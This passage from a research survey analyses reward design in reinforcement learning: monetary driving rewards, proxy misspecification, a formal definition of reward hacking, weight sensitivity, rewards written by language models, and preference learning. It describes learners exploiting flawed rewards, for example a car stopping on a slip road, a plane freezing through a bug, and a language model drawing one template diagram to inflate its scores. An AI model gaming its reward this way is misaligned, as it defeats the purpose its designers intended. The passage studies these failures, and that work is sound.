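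Using prices still leaves the question of whose preferences count. People with more money can usually pay more for the same benefit, and adding up gains and losses lets one person's profit outweigh harm to another.

### A truck with a reward in euros

*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024) uses a reward based on money. The simulated truck had to cover 2.2 kilometres of motorway among 15 cars. Electricity cost €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and the driver €50 an hour. Reaching the target earned €2.78, the expected cost of the trip plus a 20% profit. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road cost €1,000, the average amount an owner pays towards an insurance claim.

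| | Original prices | Revenue × 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 2.4 m/s | 18.2 m/s |
| Reached the target | 3.6% | 98.8% |
| Collided or left the road | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Ran out of time | 93.4% | 0.4% |
| Energy and driver costs per run | €6.88 | €3.58 |

Pathare and colleagues explain that a good trip made a profit of only €0.46 at the original prices, which was too little for the truck to learn from. At those prices, a truck that sometimes crashed could also lose less money by standing still. The faster truck's costs would have exceeded its revenue by about €0.80, and crashing in 0.8% of runs would have added an average of €8 to that loss. Standing still for the whole run would have cost about €7 in wages, provided no other vehicle hit it.

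Multiplying the revenue by 36 got the truck moving but also made much riskier driving worthwhile. If refusing the trip scores 0, Knox and colleagues' formula puts the break-even point at about 4,700 kilometres per collision at the original prices, which is farther than drunk teenagers are estimated to drive between collisions. With the larger revenue, the break-even point falls to 24 kilometres. The €1,000 collision penalty covers only the owner's costs, so a reward that counted everyone hurt in a crash would need a much larger penalty.

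Pathare and colleagues also tried introducing the costs and revenue in stages, and saw no particular advantage. The full crash penalty applied from the first stage, so the experiment didn't test raising that penalty gradually.

### Later reviews and automated checks

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found many of the same problems in driving research in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Most of the papers they reviewed simply added up the reward terms, and many others used weights set by hand. Nine left out comfort. None of the reviewed papers adapted the reward to the driving context, and the rewards consistently ignored fuel and other running costs. The review includes at least five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, so the two surveys are only partly independent.

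In a plain sum, the sizes of the terms act as weights, so Abouelazm and colleagues aren't quite right to object that it gives safety the same weight as progress. The crowd-driving reward is a plain sum, but its collision penalty starts at 500 points and rises with the square of the speed, while each second of delay subtracts only 1. As an alternative to weights, Abouelazm and colleagues suggest rulebooks, which rank the rules of driving by priority so that a car can break a minor rule to keep a more important one.

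"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no framework for validating driving rewards other than its eight checks. It describes these as hard to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving, and proposes software that generates dangerous traffic situations as a first step towards automatic checks.

Muslimani and colleagues developed a score for how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. The person can rank gambles as well as single runs, so the score can detect the faults that the second and third checks look for. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the score made them 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies, and 82% of them preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the score's use from tuning rewards to learning them.

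*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes a simpler test for rewards written by a language model. Software checks whether successful runs have higher returns than failed ones. Nobody has to rank the runs, but the test never compares a crash with a parked car, because both count as failures. All nine driving rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit would pass, because they all give a safe arrival a higher return than either failure.

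## Weight tuning and stronger optimisation put to the test, 2022 to 2026

All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how this practice affects the reward in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Designers often tune a substitute reward because a reward given only for success is hard to learn from.

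The study used the Hungry-Thirsty task, based on Singh and colleagues' simulated animal that has to drink before it can eat. The goal is for the animal to be fed as often as possible, and the designer sets a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. In computer experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that a reward can overfit a learning algorithm and its settings, meaning it works well with those but less well with others. They then observed experts designing rewards and found overfitting there too.

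The experts also tended to make the more basic mistake of setting rewards according to how good each situation and action was on its own, although a learning algorithm maximises total reward.

A simplified version of the task shows how this goes wrong. Suppose food and water are five steps apart and thirst returns ten steps after each drink. The animal earns 1 for each step when it is fed and 0 for each step when it is both hungry and thirsty. A step when it is hungry but not thirsty should earn something in between, so the designer considers 0.5 or 0.6. One animal walks to the food, eats for five steps and walks back to drink, which takes 16 steps. Another stays at the water and drinks every 11 steps.

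| Reward for hungry but not thirsty | Average per step, animal that eats | Average per step, animal that stays at the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Both numbers rank the situations sensibly, but at 0.6 the animal that never eats scores higher. A designer who looks at one situation at a time cannot notice this.

A reward found by automated search can still overfit. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over twelve numbers that define an agent's simulated needs. The researchers then added an action, absent during the search, that reset those needs without penalty. Agents trained on the chosen reward then did worse than agents trained on the task's own reward alone. In the team's earlier experiment with a hand-designed reward, agents had also learned to use an easy reset and stopped solving the task. Solving it would have earned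 more, so calculating the best behaviour under that reward would not have revealed the problem.

### What happens as the learner improves

A reward that works with one learner may fail with a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in four simulations. The learner controlled a few of the cars on a motorway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

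For each simulation, the researchers wrote a "true" reward for the intended objective and flawed proxies for it, nine in total. They trained on each proxy and measured the result with the true reward. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One had the wrong scope, because it measured speed only near the point where cars merge.

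The researchers varied the learner's capability mainly by changing the size of its neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The table shows how many proxies led to a lower true reward:

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the sudden drops came when the reward used average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so it never merged.

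A hypothetical example shows why this increases the reward. Suppose ten cars each cover 600 metres at 20 metres per second, so every trip takes 30 seconds. If one car stops on the slip road, the other nine can drive at 25 metres per second. The average speed rises to 22.5 metres per second, because the stopped car adds only one zero to the average. But once that car has waited five minutes, the average trip time is almost 52 seconds and still rising.

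In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and the cost of a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit is worth about 4,200 units. The proxy measured only medical risk. Larger networks reduced that risk further but used so much more insulin that the treatment became more expensive overall. This is a failure for a patient who mainly needs to keep costs down, but a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

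The COVID result is also debatable. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because the true reward included a political penalty for restricting people before they could see signs of an outbreak.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Some of the trained agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anything.

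The researchers also varied training time, the precision of the learner's actions and the quality of its information. Wrong weights look more harmful in these tests than in the table. When a Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose with training and then fell, although larger networks had caused no drop. The categories also overlap, because the proxy that ignored political cost is classed as a wrong concept but could equally be classed as a weight of zero. Nine proxies are too few to establish that wrong weights do less harm than wrong terms, particularly as the study did not match the sizes of the errors.

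Checking a proxy on ordinary runs would often have given false reassurance. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across 30 runs, but the learner still ended up with a lower true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, each detector in their main results picked out the problematic one less than 60% of the time in at least one of five tests, where guessing would achieve 50%.

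Later systems with stronger search have exposed similar flaws in established benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes rewards and revises them after seeing the results. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers who watched them judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the benchmark's reward is at fault, not just the learner. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

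This study shows that people can use a reward as a benchmark without noticing what it permits. It does not directly test Pan and colleagues' trend, because it did not compare weaker learners with stronger ones.

### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

People often cite Goodhart's law to explain such failures. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure", and a simple formula for an imperfect reward:

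r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

Here q is true quality, s is something irrelevant that also raises the reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how closely the reward follows quality. Suppose α is 0.8. An answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 earns 0.74. A worse answer, with q = 0.7 and s = 0.5, earns 0.66, so the better answer still ranks higher. But if a stronger search finds an answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1, that answer earns 0.76 and ranks above the better one. The reward function is the same in both cases, and it fails only once the search reaches extreme values of s.

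Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however hard a learner optimises it. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises one return and lowers the other. A switch may still raise one return and leave the other unchanged.

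In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable, because no set of rooms is better than another under one reward and worse under the other. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the owner prefers the reverse.

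Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of its days, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of rewards is hackable if the set of possible policies is rich enough. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless for choosing between policies.

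The proof is geometric. A policy determines how often the robot takes each action in each situation, and these frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward, so a reward function can be drawn as an arrow in the same space. If two reward functions' arrows differ in direction in a way that affects how policies are ranked, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. When the robot can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, one of its policies lies at the end of that step.

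The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The theorem still holds when the set is limited to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, because both sets contain an open set.

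For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, which fails if all the policies lie on a single line. Suppose the robot's policies differ only in how often it mops instead of sweeping. Every reward then increases with more mopping, decreases, or stays constant, so any two rewards that aren't constant must rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

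The 2026 paper also extends the main result to simulators. Even with the right reward, an inaccurate simulator can rank two policies in the wrong order, and on rich sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee avoiding this error. Malmir and colleagues' service robot may have had this problem, since the simulated pedestrians didn't slow down for the robot as real people might.

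A reward that is hackable in this sense will not necessarily be hacked. Suppose the mail robot's designer sets the penalty for a bump at 20 seconds when the true figure is 21. The designer's reward favours a bump that saves 20.5 seconds and the true reward does not, so the two are hackable, although the error would hardly matter. The definition also counts pairs of policies that no learner would find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, as Skalse and colleagues point out. They acknowledge both problems.

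*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the mail robot already in service, a proxy with a penalty of 20 instead of 21 would almost certainly not count as hackable. This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, but applying it requires the true reward.

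### Measuring how far a ranking is wrong

The theorem gives only a yes or a no, and the answer is nearly always that the proxy is hackable. Muslimani and colleagues' score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, instead measures how far a person's ranking of runs or gambles differs from the reward function's. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs, C is the number that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in the first and second rankings. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

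In Muslimani and colleagues' car example, a cautious person ranks a successful drive (10 points) first, then staying parked (0), then a drive with a 10% chance of a crash, and a crash last. The score depends on the penalty for a crash:

| Reward for a crash | Expected return of the risky drive | Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 of 6, with one tie | 0.91 |
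| −100 | −1 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| −1,000,000 | −99,991 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

The last two rewards get the same perfect score, although the last one ranks staying parked above a drive with a one in 50,000 chance of a crash. This would show up in the score only if someone added a much safer drive to the list. The score also weights every pair equally, so the one wrong pair at −50 lowers it by a third of a point, even though that pair could decide whether the car drives at all.

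The 41% improvement in Muslimani and colleagues' user study is encouraging, but the study had only 11 practitioners, and they had to pick the best of several reward functions, which is easier than writing one.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient to grade new rewards against a known true reward on 500 trajectories. They collected the trajectories at different stages of training a policy with the true reward, so the sample includes both clumsy and skilled behaviour. The score doesn't cover behaviour outside the sample, and the sample may still miss the behaviour that matters most, because a learner trained on a flawed proxy can reach states that a learner trained on the true reward never reaches, such as being parked on a slip road.

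### An arm that worked with almost any weights

If nearly every proxy is hackable, designers might seem to need exact weights. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, found otherwise in one setting. They trained more than 500 policies to move a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In the main task, the arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The reward was:

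r = w_b · bonus − w_d · distance − w_e · effort

The bonus is 1 for pressing the right button, distance measures how far the fingertip is from it, and effort measures how hard the muscles work. The researchers changed one weight at a time:

| Weight changed | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, without an effort term | 0 to 100 | 100% success from 0.5 upwards, low success at 0 and 0.25 |
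| Distance, without an effort term | 0.1 to 10 | Hardly any difference |
| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Failure at the highest weights for three of four effort measures |

Selder and colleagues describe the distance weights as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the values they list span only two. Even across that range, changing the weight had remarkably little effect.

Leaving out a term did far more damage. Trained on the bonus alone, the arm learned to press only the green button reliably. With only the distance term, it moved to the right button but touched it from the side without pressing it.

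The arithmetic explains most of this. Compare an arm that presses the button with one that hangs still. The first earns the bonus and reduces the distance, while the second saves effort. Pressing ranks higher when:

w_b + w_d × (distance saved) > w_e × (effort spent)

If the effort weight is zero, every positive choice of the other two weights satisfies this. Getting closer and pressing the button go together, so the designer doesn't have to trade one off against the other. When the effort weight is above zero, the terms conflict, and a large enough effort weight makes hanging motionless the better choice, which matches the failures in the last row.

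The inequality doesn't explain why a bonus of 0.25 was too small. A likely reason is that pressing a button starts the next trial, in which the target may be a different button some distance away. The distance penalty is 0.063 per step at 10 centimetres, so four steps at that distance cancel the bonus. An arm that rests against the right button without pressing it avoids this loss until the trial times out. Selder and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits both the side contacts and the success at higher weights.

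A bonus can also be too large. Raising its weight from 8 to 100 doubled the training time from 12 million to 24 million steps. In another task, the arm had to follow a moving target and could earn the bonus at every step. A weight of 8 made the arm less accurate in this task than weights of 1 or below.

So the arm's behaviour stayed the same across wide ranges of weights and changed at the thresholds between them. Likewise, any bump penalty above 15 points ranks the mail robot's careful run above its hasty one, whether the designer picks 20 or 2,000. The exact number matters only near a threshold, but designers rarely know where the thresholds are.

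### A language model that got worse at what it was rewarded for

Developers also write rewards by hand when they train language models. A program can award 1 point for the correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for any other, or it can run tests on code. Developers may also add points for following a required format or subtract points for length, and they must then decide how much weight to give each part of the reward, as robot designers do.

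Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reward of this kind. They trained two openly available language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn a written description of a business process into a flow diagram. A program scored each diagram between 0 and 1 in three ways:

- Syntax is the average of 16 rule checks, such as whether the diagram has a start and an end.
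- Readability is the average of 15 measures of complexity. Several of them favour small diagrams, much as a length penalty favours short answers.
- Meaning is the average of seven measures of similarity to a correct diagram.

The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores. If the output was not a valid diagram, the reward was −1 instead.

The models usually learned from 1,552 worked examples before reinforcement learning began. The table shows Llama's results on 105 new descriptions, with the quality scores averaged over valid diagrams only:

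| Llama's training | Syntax | Readability | Meaning | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Examples, then equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Examples, then 60% of the weight on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Equal weights without examples | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |

Raising the weight on syntax from a third to 60% made syntax much worse. The numbers are only weak evidence that results are sensitive to the weights, or that reward hacking occurred.

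The model trained on the syntax-heavy reward scored badly on that reward, whereas a model that had hacked it would score well. Its valid diagrams average 0.68 under that reward, compared with 0.86 for the model trained on equal weights. Counting each invalid output as −1 widens the gap to 0.32 against 0.81. The syntax-heavy reward therefore gives the better model a much higher score, but training on it failed to produce a model that good.

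The last row of the table also supports this. Llama got almost identical scores under equal weights when it had not seen the examples first, so it can get stuck at that level of quality without any emphasis on syntax. Among models trained without examples, the syntax-heavy reward produced better syntax than equal weights did (0.769 against 0.664), although only 26 of the syntax-heavy model's diagrams were valid. The extra weight on syntax barely affected Qwen, which had a syntax score of 0.881, compared with 0.888 under equal weights.

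Rombach and colleagues suspect the training method. For each description, the model writes four diagrams, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three diagrams score 0.80 and one scores 0.82, the best one gets +1.73 and the others −0.58. If three score 0 and one scores 1, the results are the same. Trivial differences between diagrams can therefore affect training as strongly as large ones. Rombach and colleagues think this happened with the syntax-heavy reward, because Llama's diagrams already had similar syntax after the worked examples.

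Chance may have contributed too. The researchers tested equal weights twice, using two programs that calculate the same reward differently, and Llama's syntax score was 0.869 with one and 0.926 with the other. The drop to 0.662 is more than four times that gap, so chance is unlikely to account for all of it. But they trained only one model per setting, so nobody knows how often a repeat would collapse.

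### One template for every process

With equal weights, removing the penalty for invalid diagrams (a reward of 0 instead of −1) led to Qwen's most striking failure. The model drew nearly the same simple structure for every description, however complicated the process. The structure satisfied about 12 of the 16 syntax rules and scored 0.964 for readability, since small diagrams are easy to read. Its score for meaning fell to 0.547, from 0.595 before reinforcement learning.

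Rombach and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, a comparison that fits Qwen better than Llama. Counting invalid outputs as 0, Qwen's average reward rose from 0.56 to 0.75 during reinforcement learning while its diagrams became less faithful to the descriptions. Yet the template did not earn the highest reward available. The Qwen model trained with the −1 penalty drew varied diagrams and would have earned slightly more, 0.76, even under the reward without the penalty.

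Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different diagrams to be valid. This is harder to believe given how training rescales the rewards. If three of four diagrams score about 0.8 and the fourth is invalid, the invalid one ends up at −1.73 after rescaling whether its reward was 0 or −1. Changing the penalty should therefore have had little effect on how strongly the model learned to avoid invalid output. But the syntax score also fell without the penalty when Qwen started without worked examples, from 0.875 to 0.784, so the effect may well be real even if the explanation isn't right.

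### Why the two studies differ

The arm study and the language-model study measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether weights matter. Without an effort term, the arm's two reward terms favoured the same movement, and success meant pressing the button, so many slightly different policies counted as equally good. In the language-model study, the diagram scores can conflict because a faithful diagram of a complicated process is less readable than a simple diagram. Those scores are also averages of many checks, so they show small declines that a success rate would hide.

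The learners also trained differently. The arm practised a four-button task for 35 million steps, and the researchers repeated many of the training runs, up to seven times each. The language models started with behaviour they had already learned and went through their 1,552 descriptions once, learning from four attempts at each. A change in weights can alter what such a model learns early on and leave it stuck, even when the best behaviour under the new weights is nearly the same as before.

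Neither study tested the kind of choice that made the driving rewards dangerous, such as how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision. Those terms conflict directly, and collisions are so rare that a designer could train a car many times without seeing the effect of a wrong weight. The arm's tolerance for different weights when pressing a button is therefore no reason to take less care in setting the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

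Adjusting the weights further seems to help little when the terms already fit the task. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each round of revision helped less than the one before. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly changed the weights rather than the terms.

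## Language models as reward writers and comparisons as a source of weights, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, some researchers have used language models to do much of the trial and error of reward design. Others still leave the trade-offs to people, but ask them which of two runs they prefer instead of asking for numerical weights.

### A language model that writes reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues set the pattern with *Eureka* (2023). The designer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's source code and a fitness function that scores a trained policy. The rest is automatic:

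1. A language model writes a batch of reward functions as computer code.
2. The software trains a policy with each one.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the software keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. The language model receives that function, its score and a summary of how each reward term changed during training, then writes the next batch.

The published version writes 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, so one search trains 80 policies. It needs that many because the first attempts vary widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of eight reward functions for a robot arm that has to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the trained policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

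Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks needed a pair of robot hands, for example to pass an object from one to the other. The language model's rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the language model's rewards, because the method selected them using the same kind of score that decided the winner.

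Singh and colleagues had similarly searched through 3,240 rewards for their simulated animal. The language model replaces exhaustive search with educated guesses, which makes the method usable on a robot with dozens of joints. But in both cases a person has to write the fitness function. This is easy for a task like pressing a button, which either succeeds or fails, but for driving well it is as hard as writing the reward itself.

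### Judging the behaviour from video

A success rate also doesn't measure how the robot succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the target, which counted as a success.

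Their system, RDA, uses a model that can interpret images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each one. After training, it scores videos of each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and writes an explanation of each score. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score. The model then rewrites any vague subtasks and revises the code.

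In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso on it. The model attributed the weak hand contact to the points for moving the box outweighing the points for touching it. It then multiplied the points for moving the box by the weaker of the two hand contacts, rather than raising the weight on contact. If one hand presses firmly (1) and the other not at all (0), the robot earns nothing for moving the box, whereas multiplying by the average contact (0.5) would still give it half the points. Floreano and Mondada's 1994 formula also multiplied its factors, so a zero in one made the whole product zero.

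The humanoid was already delivering the package every time in an early round, when its alignment score was only 0.30. Later revisions raised the score to 0.68. The alignment score came from another model, GPT-4.1, which rated videos for how well they followed the instruction. The table shows the averages for 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks:

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
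|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| The benchmark's designers | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

Most of the gain over Eureka seems to come from the video analysis. When Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time on two tasks, this part raised the average alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82.

The low alignment of the human-written humanoid rewards is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the rewards were designed before the instructions existed. The benchmark came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the human designers had not been trying to meet requirements such as making the robot stand behind the package. The success rates are a fairer comparison, and the human-written rewards did badly on those too.

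Writing a term for each subtask can also backfire. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. Shaping rewards have long had this problem, and language models can introduce it just as people can.

### Six methods on equal terms

Papers on these systems usually test them with different learners, simulators and language models, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs the published methods as different settings of one program. The paper compared six methods on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. All but one of the methods trained 40 policies per search.

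A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps several populations of rewards and combines them, whereas Eureka refines only the best one. RDA did better than REvolve on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
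- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by how often the policy succeeds
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its own work

Tips on reward design made no clear difference, and neither did asking a model to judge each policy several times. With nine tasks, small benefits could easily have gone unnoticed. But the result fits Booth and colleagues' finding that people's intuitions about improving a reward are often poor.

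One discarded idea was to check, before training, whether a new reward function gave an expert's demonstration more points than random behaviour. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. Language models of this strength evidently don't make mistakes that crude, and the check would miss the mistakes they do make.

Revising a reward also didn't bring it closer to the one the benchmark's designers had written. The distance between the two, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. It barely predicted how well the policies scored. Different reward functions can lead to equally good policies, so a designer can't judge a generated reward by how much it resembles a human one.

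This study produced the high-scoring but unnatural humanoids and the robot that pressed on a patient's arm hard enough to cause severe pain. The two researchers who rated the policies agreed more on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54).

Two raters are too few to settle how a robot should feed someone, but they are enough to judge the humanoids, which moved forward by flailing. Of the 73 ratings given to the humanoids, 70 were "unnatural", the bottom of the scale. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so that result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

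### Turning comparisons into weights

A person who can't say how many seconds a bump is worth may still be able to say which of two runs is better. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of turning such answers into numbers in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers run A to run B depends on the difference between their returns:

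P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's return is 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if it is 5 points higher, it is 99.3%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

Suppose ten people compare the mail robot's careful run with its hasty run, which is 15 seconds faster but has one bump, and eight prefer the careful run. Under the model, the careful run must then score ln(8/2), or 1.39, points higher. Suppose the same people split evenly when the hasty run saves 30 seconds instead. One bump must then carry the same penalty as 30 seconds. Together, these results give weights of 0.092 per second and 2.77 per bump.

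Both weights were inferred from people's disagreement, which showed how close each choice was, so nobody had to specify them. The size of the weights matters here as well as their ratio. Multiplying both by ten would leave the ranking of runs unchanged but would predict that practically everyone prefers the careful run. Inverse reward design similarly treats a designer's choice of reward as evidence.

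Unanimous answers are much less informative. If all ten people prefer the careful run, the fit keeps improving as the penalty for a bump grows, so the answers set a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. This is a serious limitation for cars, because practically everyone would rather arrive late than crash, whether the right penalty is 1,000 points or 5 million. To tell those penalties apart, people would have to compare something like two fleets' records over a year, where one fleet had a few more crashes and the other had many more late arrivals.

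Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the model into deep reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short clips of a system's behaviour, and a neural network learned a reward that explained their answers. The system trained on that reward and produced new clips to compare. This became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Designers no longer have to choose the reward's terms or weights, but the reward is a neural network, so nobody can read off its trade-offs.

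### Narrowing the weights one answer at a time

Shi and Knox also use comparisons, but they keep the weighted sum so that people can read the result. Their three-step process starts well before anyone makes a comparison.

The designer first lists what the task should achieve and asks why each item matters. For example, drivers want to avoid traffic and roadworks to save time, and they want a smooth ride because jolts are unpleasant. These reasons become the real objectives, and the designer looks for a measurable quantity that tracks each one, such as trip time in minutes. If an objective has no good measure, the designer splits it into smaller ones. If a learner could easily game a measure, the designer adds others, so that gaming all of them requires roughly the right behaviour.

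The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram of which measures cause which, and scores each measure by how hard it is to obtain. A measure is covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total score that covers every measure.

Suppose passengers' comfort depends on hard braking and sharp turning, while brake wear depends on hard braking alone. A comfort survey costs 10 and a brake inspection costs 5, but the car can record braking and turning for 1 each, which covers both outcomes for 2 instead of 15.

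This saves money and avoids counting the same harm twice, but it conflicts with the advice in Knox and colleagues' audit of driving rewards to reward results rather than ways of driving. The designer can discourage the substitution by penalizing braking more heavily, but has to choose the size of that penalty by judgement too.

In the last step, the software generates pairs of hypothetical runs, described only by their totals, and the person chooses the run they prefer from each pair. Each choice rules out all the weights that would have ranked the two runs the other way.

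Suppose the mail robot's reward gives points for each minute saved, every ten sharp turns avoided and each bump avoided. Only the ratios between the three weights matter, so they can be set to add up to 1. The possible combinations then form a triangle, and at its centre each weight is a third. The software asks for a comparison of two runs with the same amount of turning, where run A is a minute faster and run B has one fewer bump. The runs tie wherever the weights for time and bumps are equal. Those points form a line through the centre that divides the triangle in half, so preferring either run rules out one half.

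If the person chooses B, a bump must count at least as much as a minute. Weights of 0.2 for time, 0.3 for turning and 0.5 for bumps remain possible, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are ruled out. The answer gives no information about turning by itself. The person could next be asked whether avoiding ten sharp turns is worth two minutes, which would halve the remaining area again. Shi and Knox use more elaborate definitions of the centre that work for any number of terms, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

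A single wrong answer can ruin the result. Suppose the person really considers a bump as bad as a ten-minute delay but misreads the first question and picks the faster run. The table shows what the software believes a bump is worth if the next four questions also concern bumps and time, and the person answers all of them correctly:

| Answers so far | No mistakes | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
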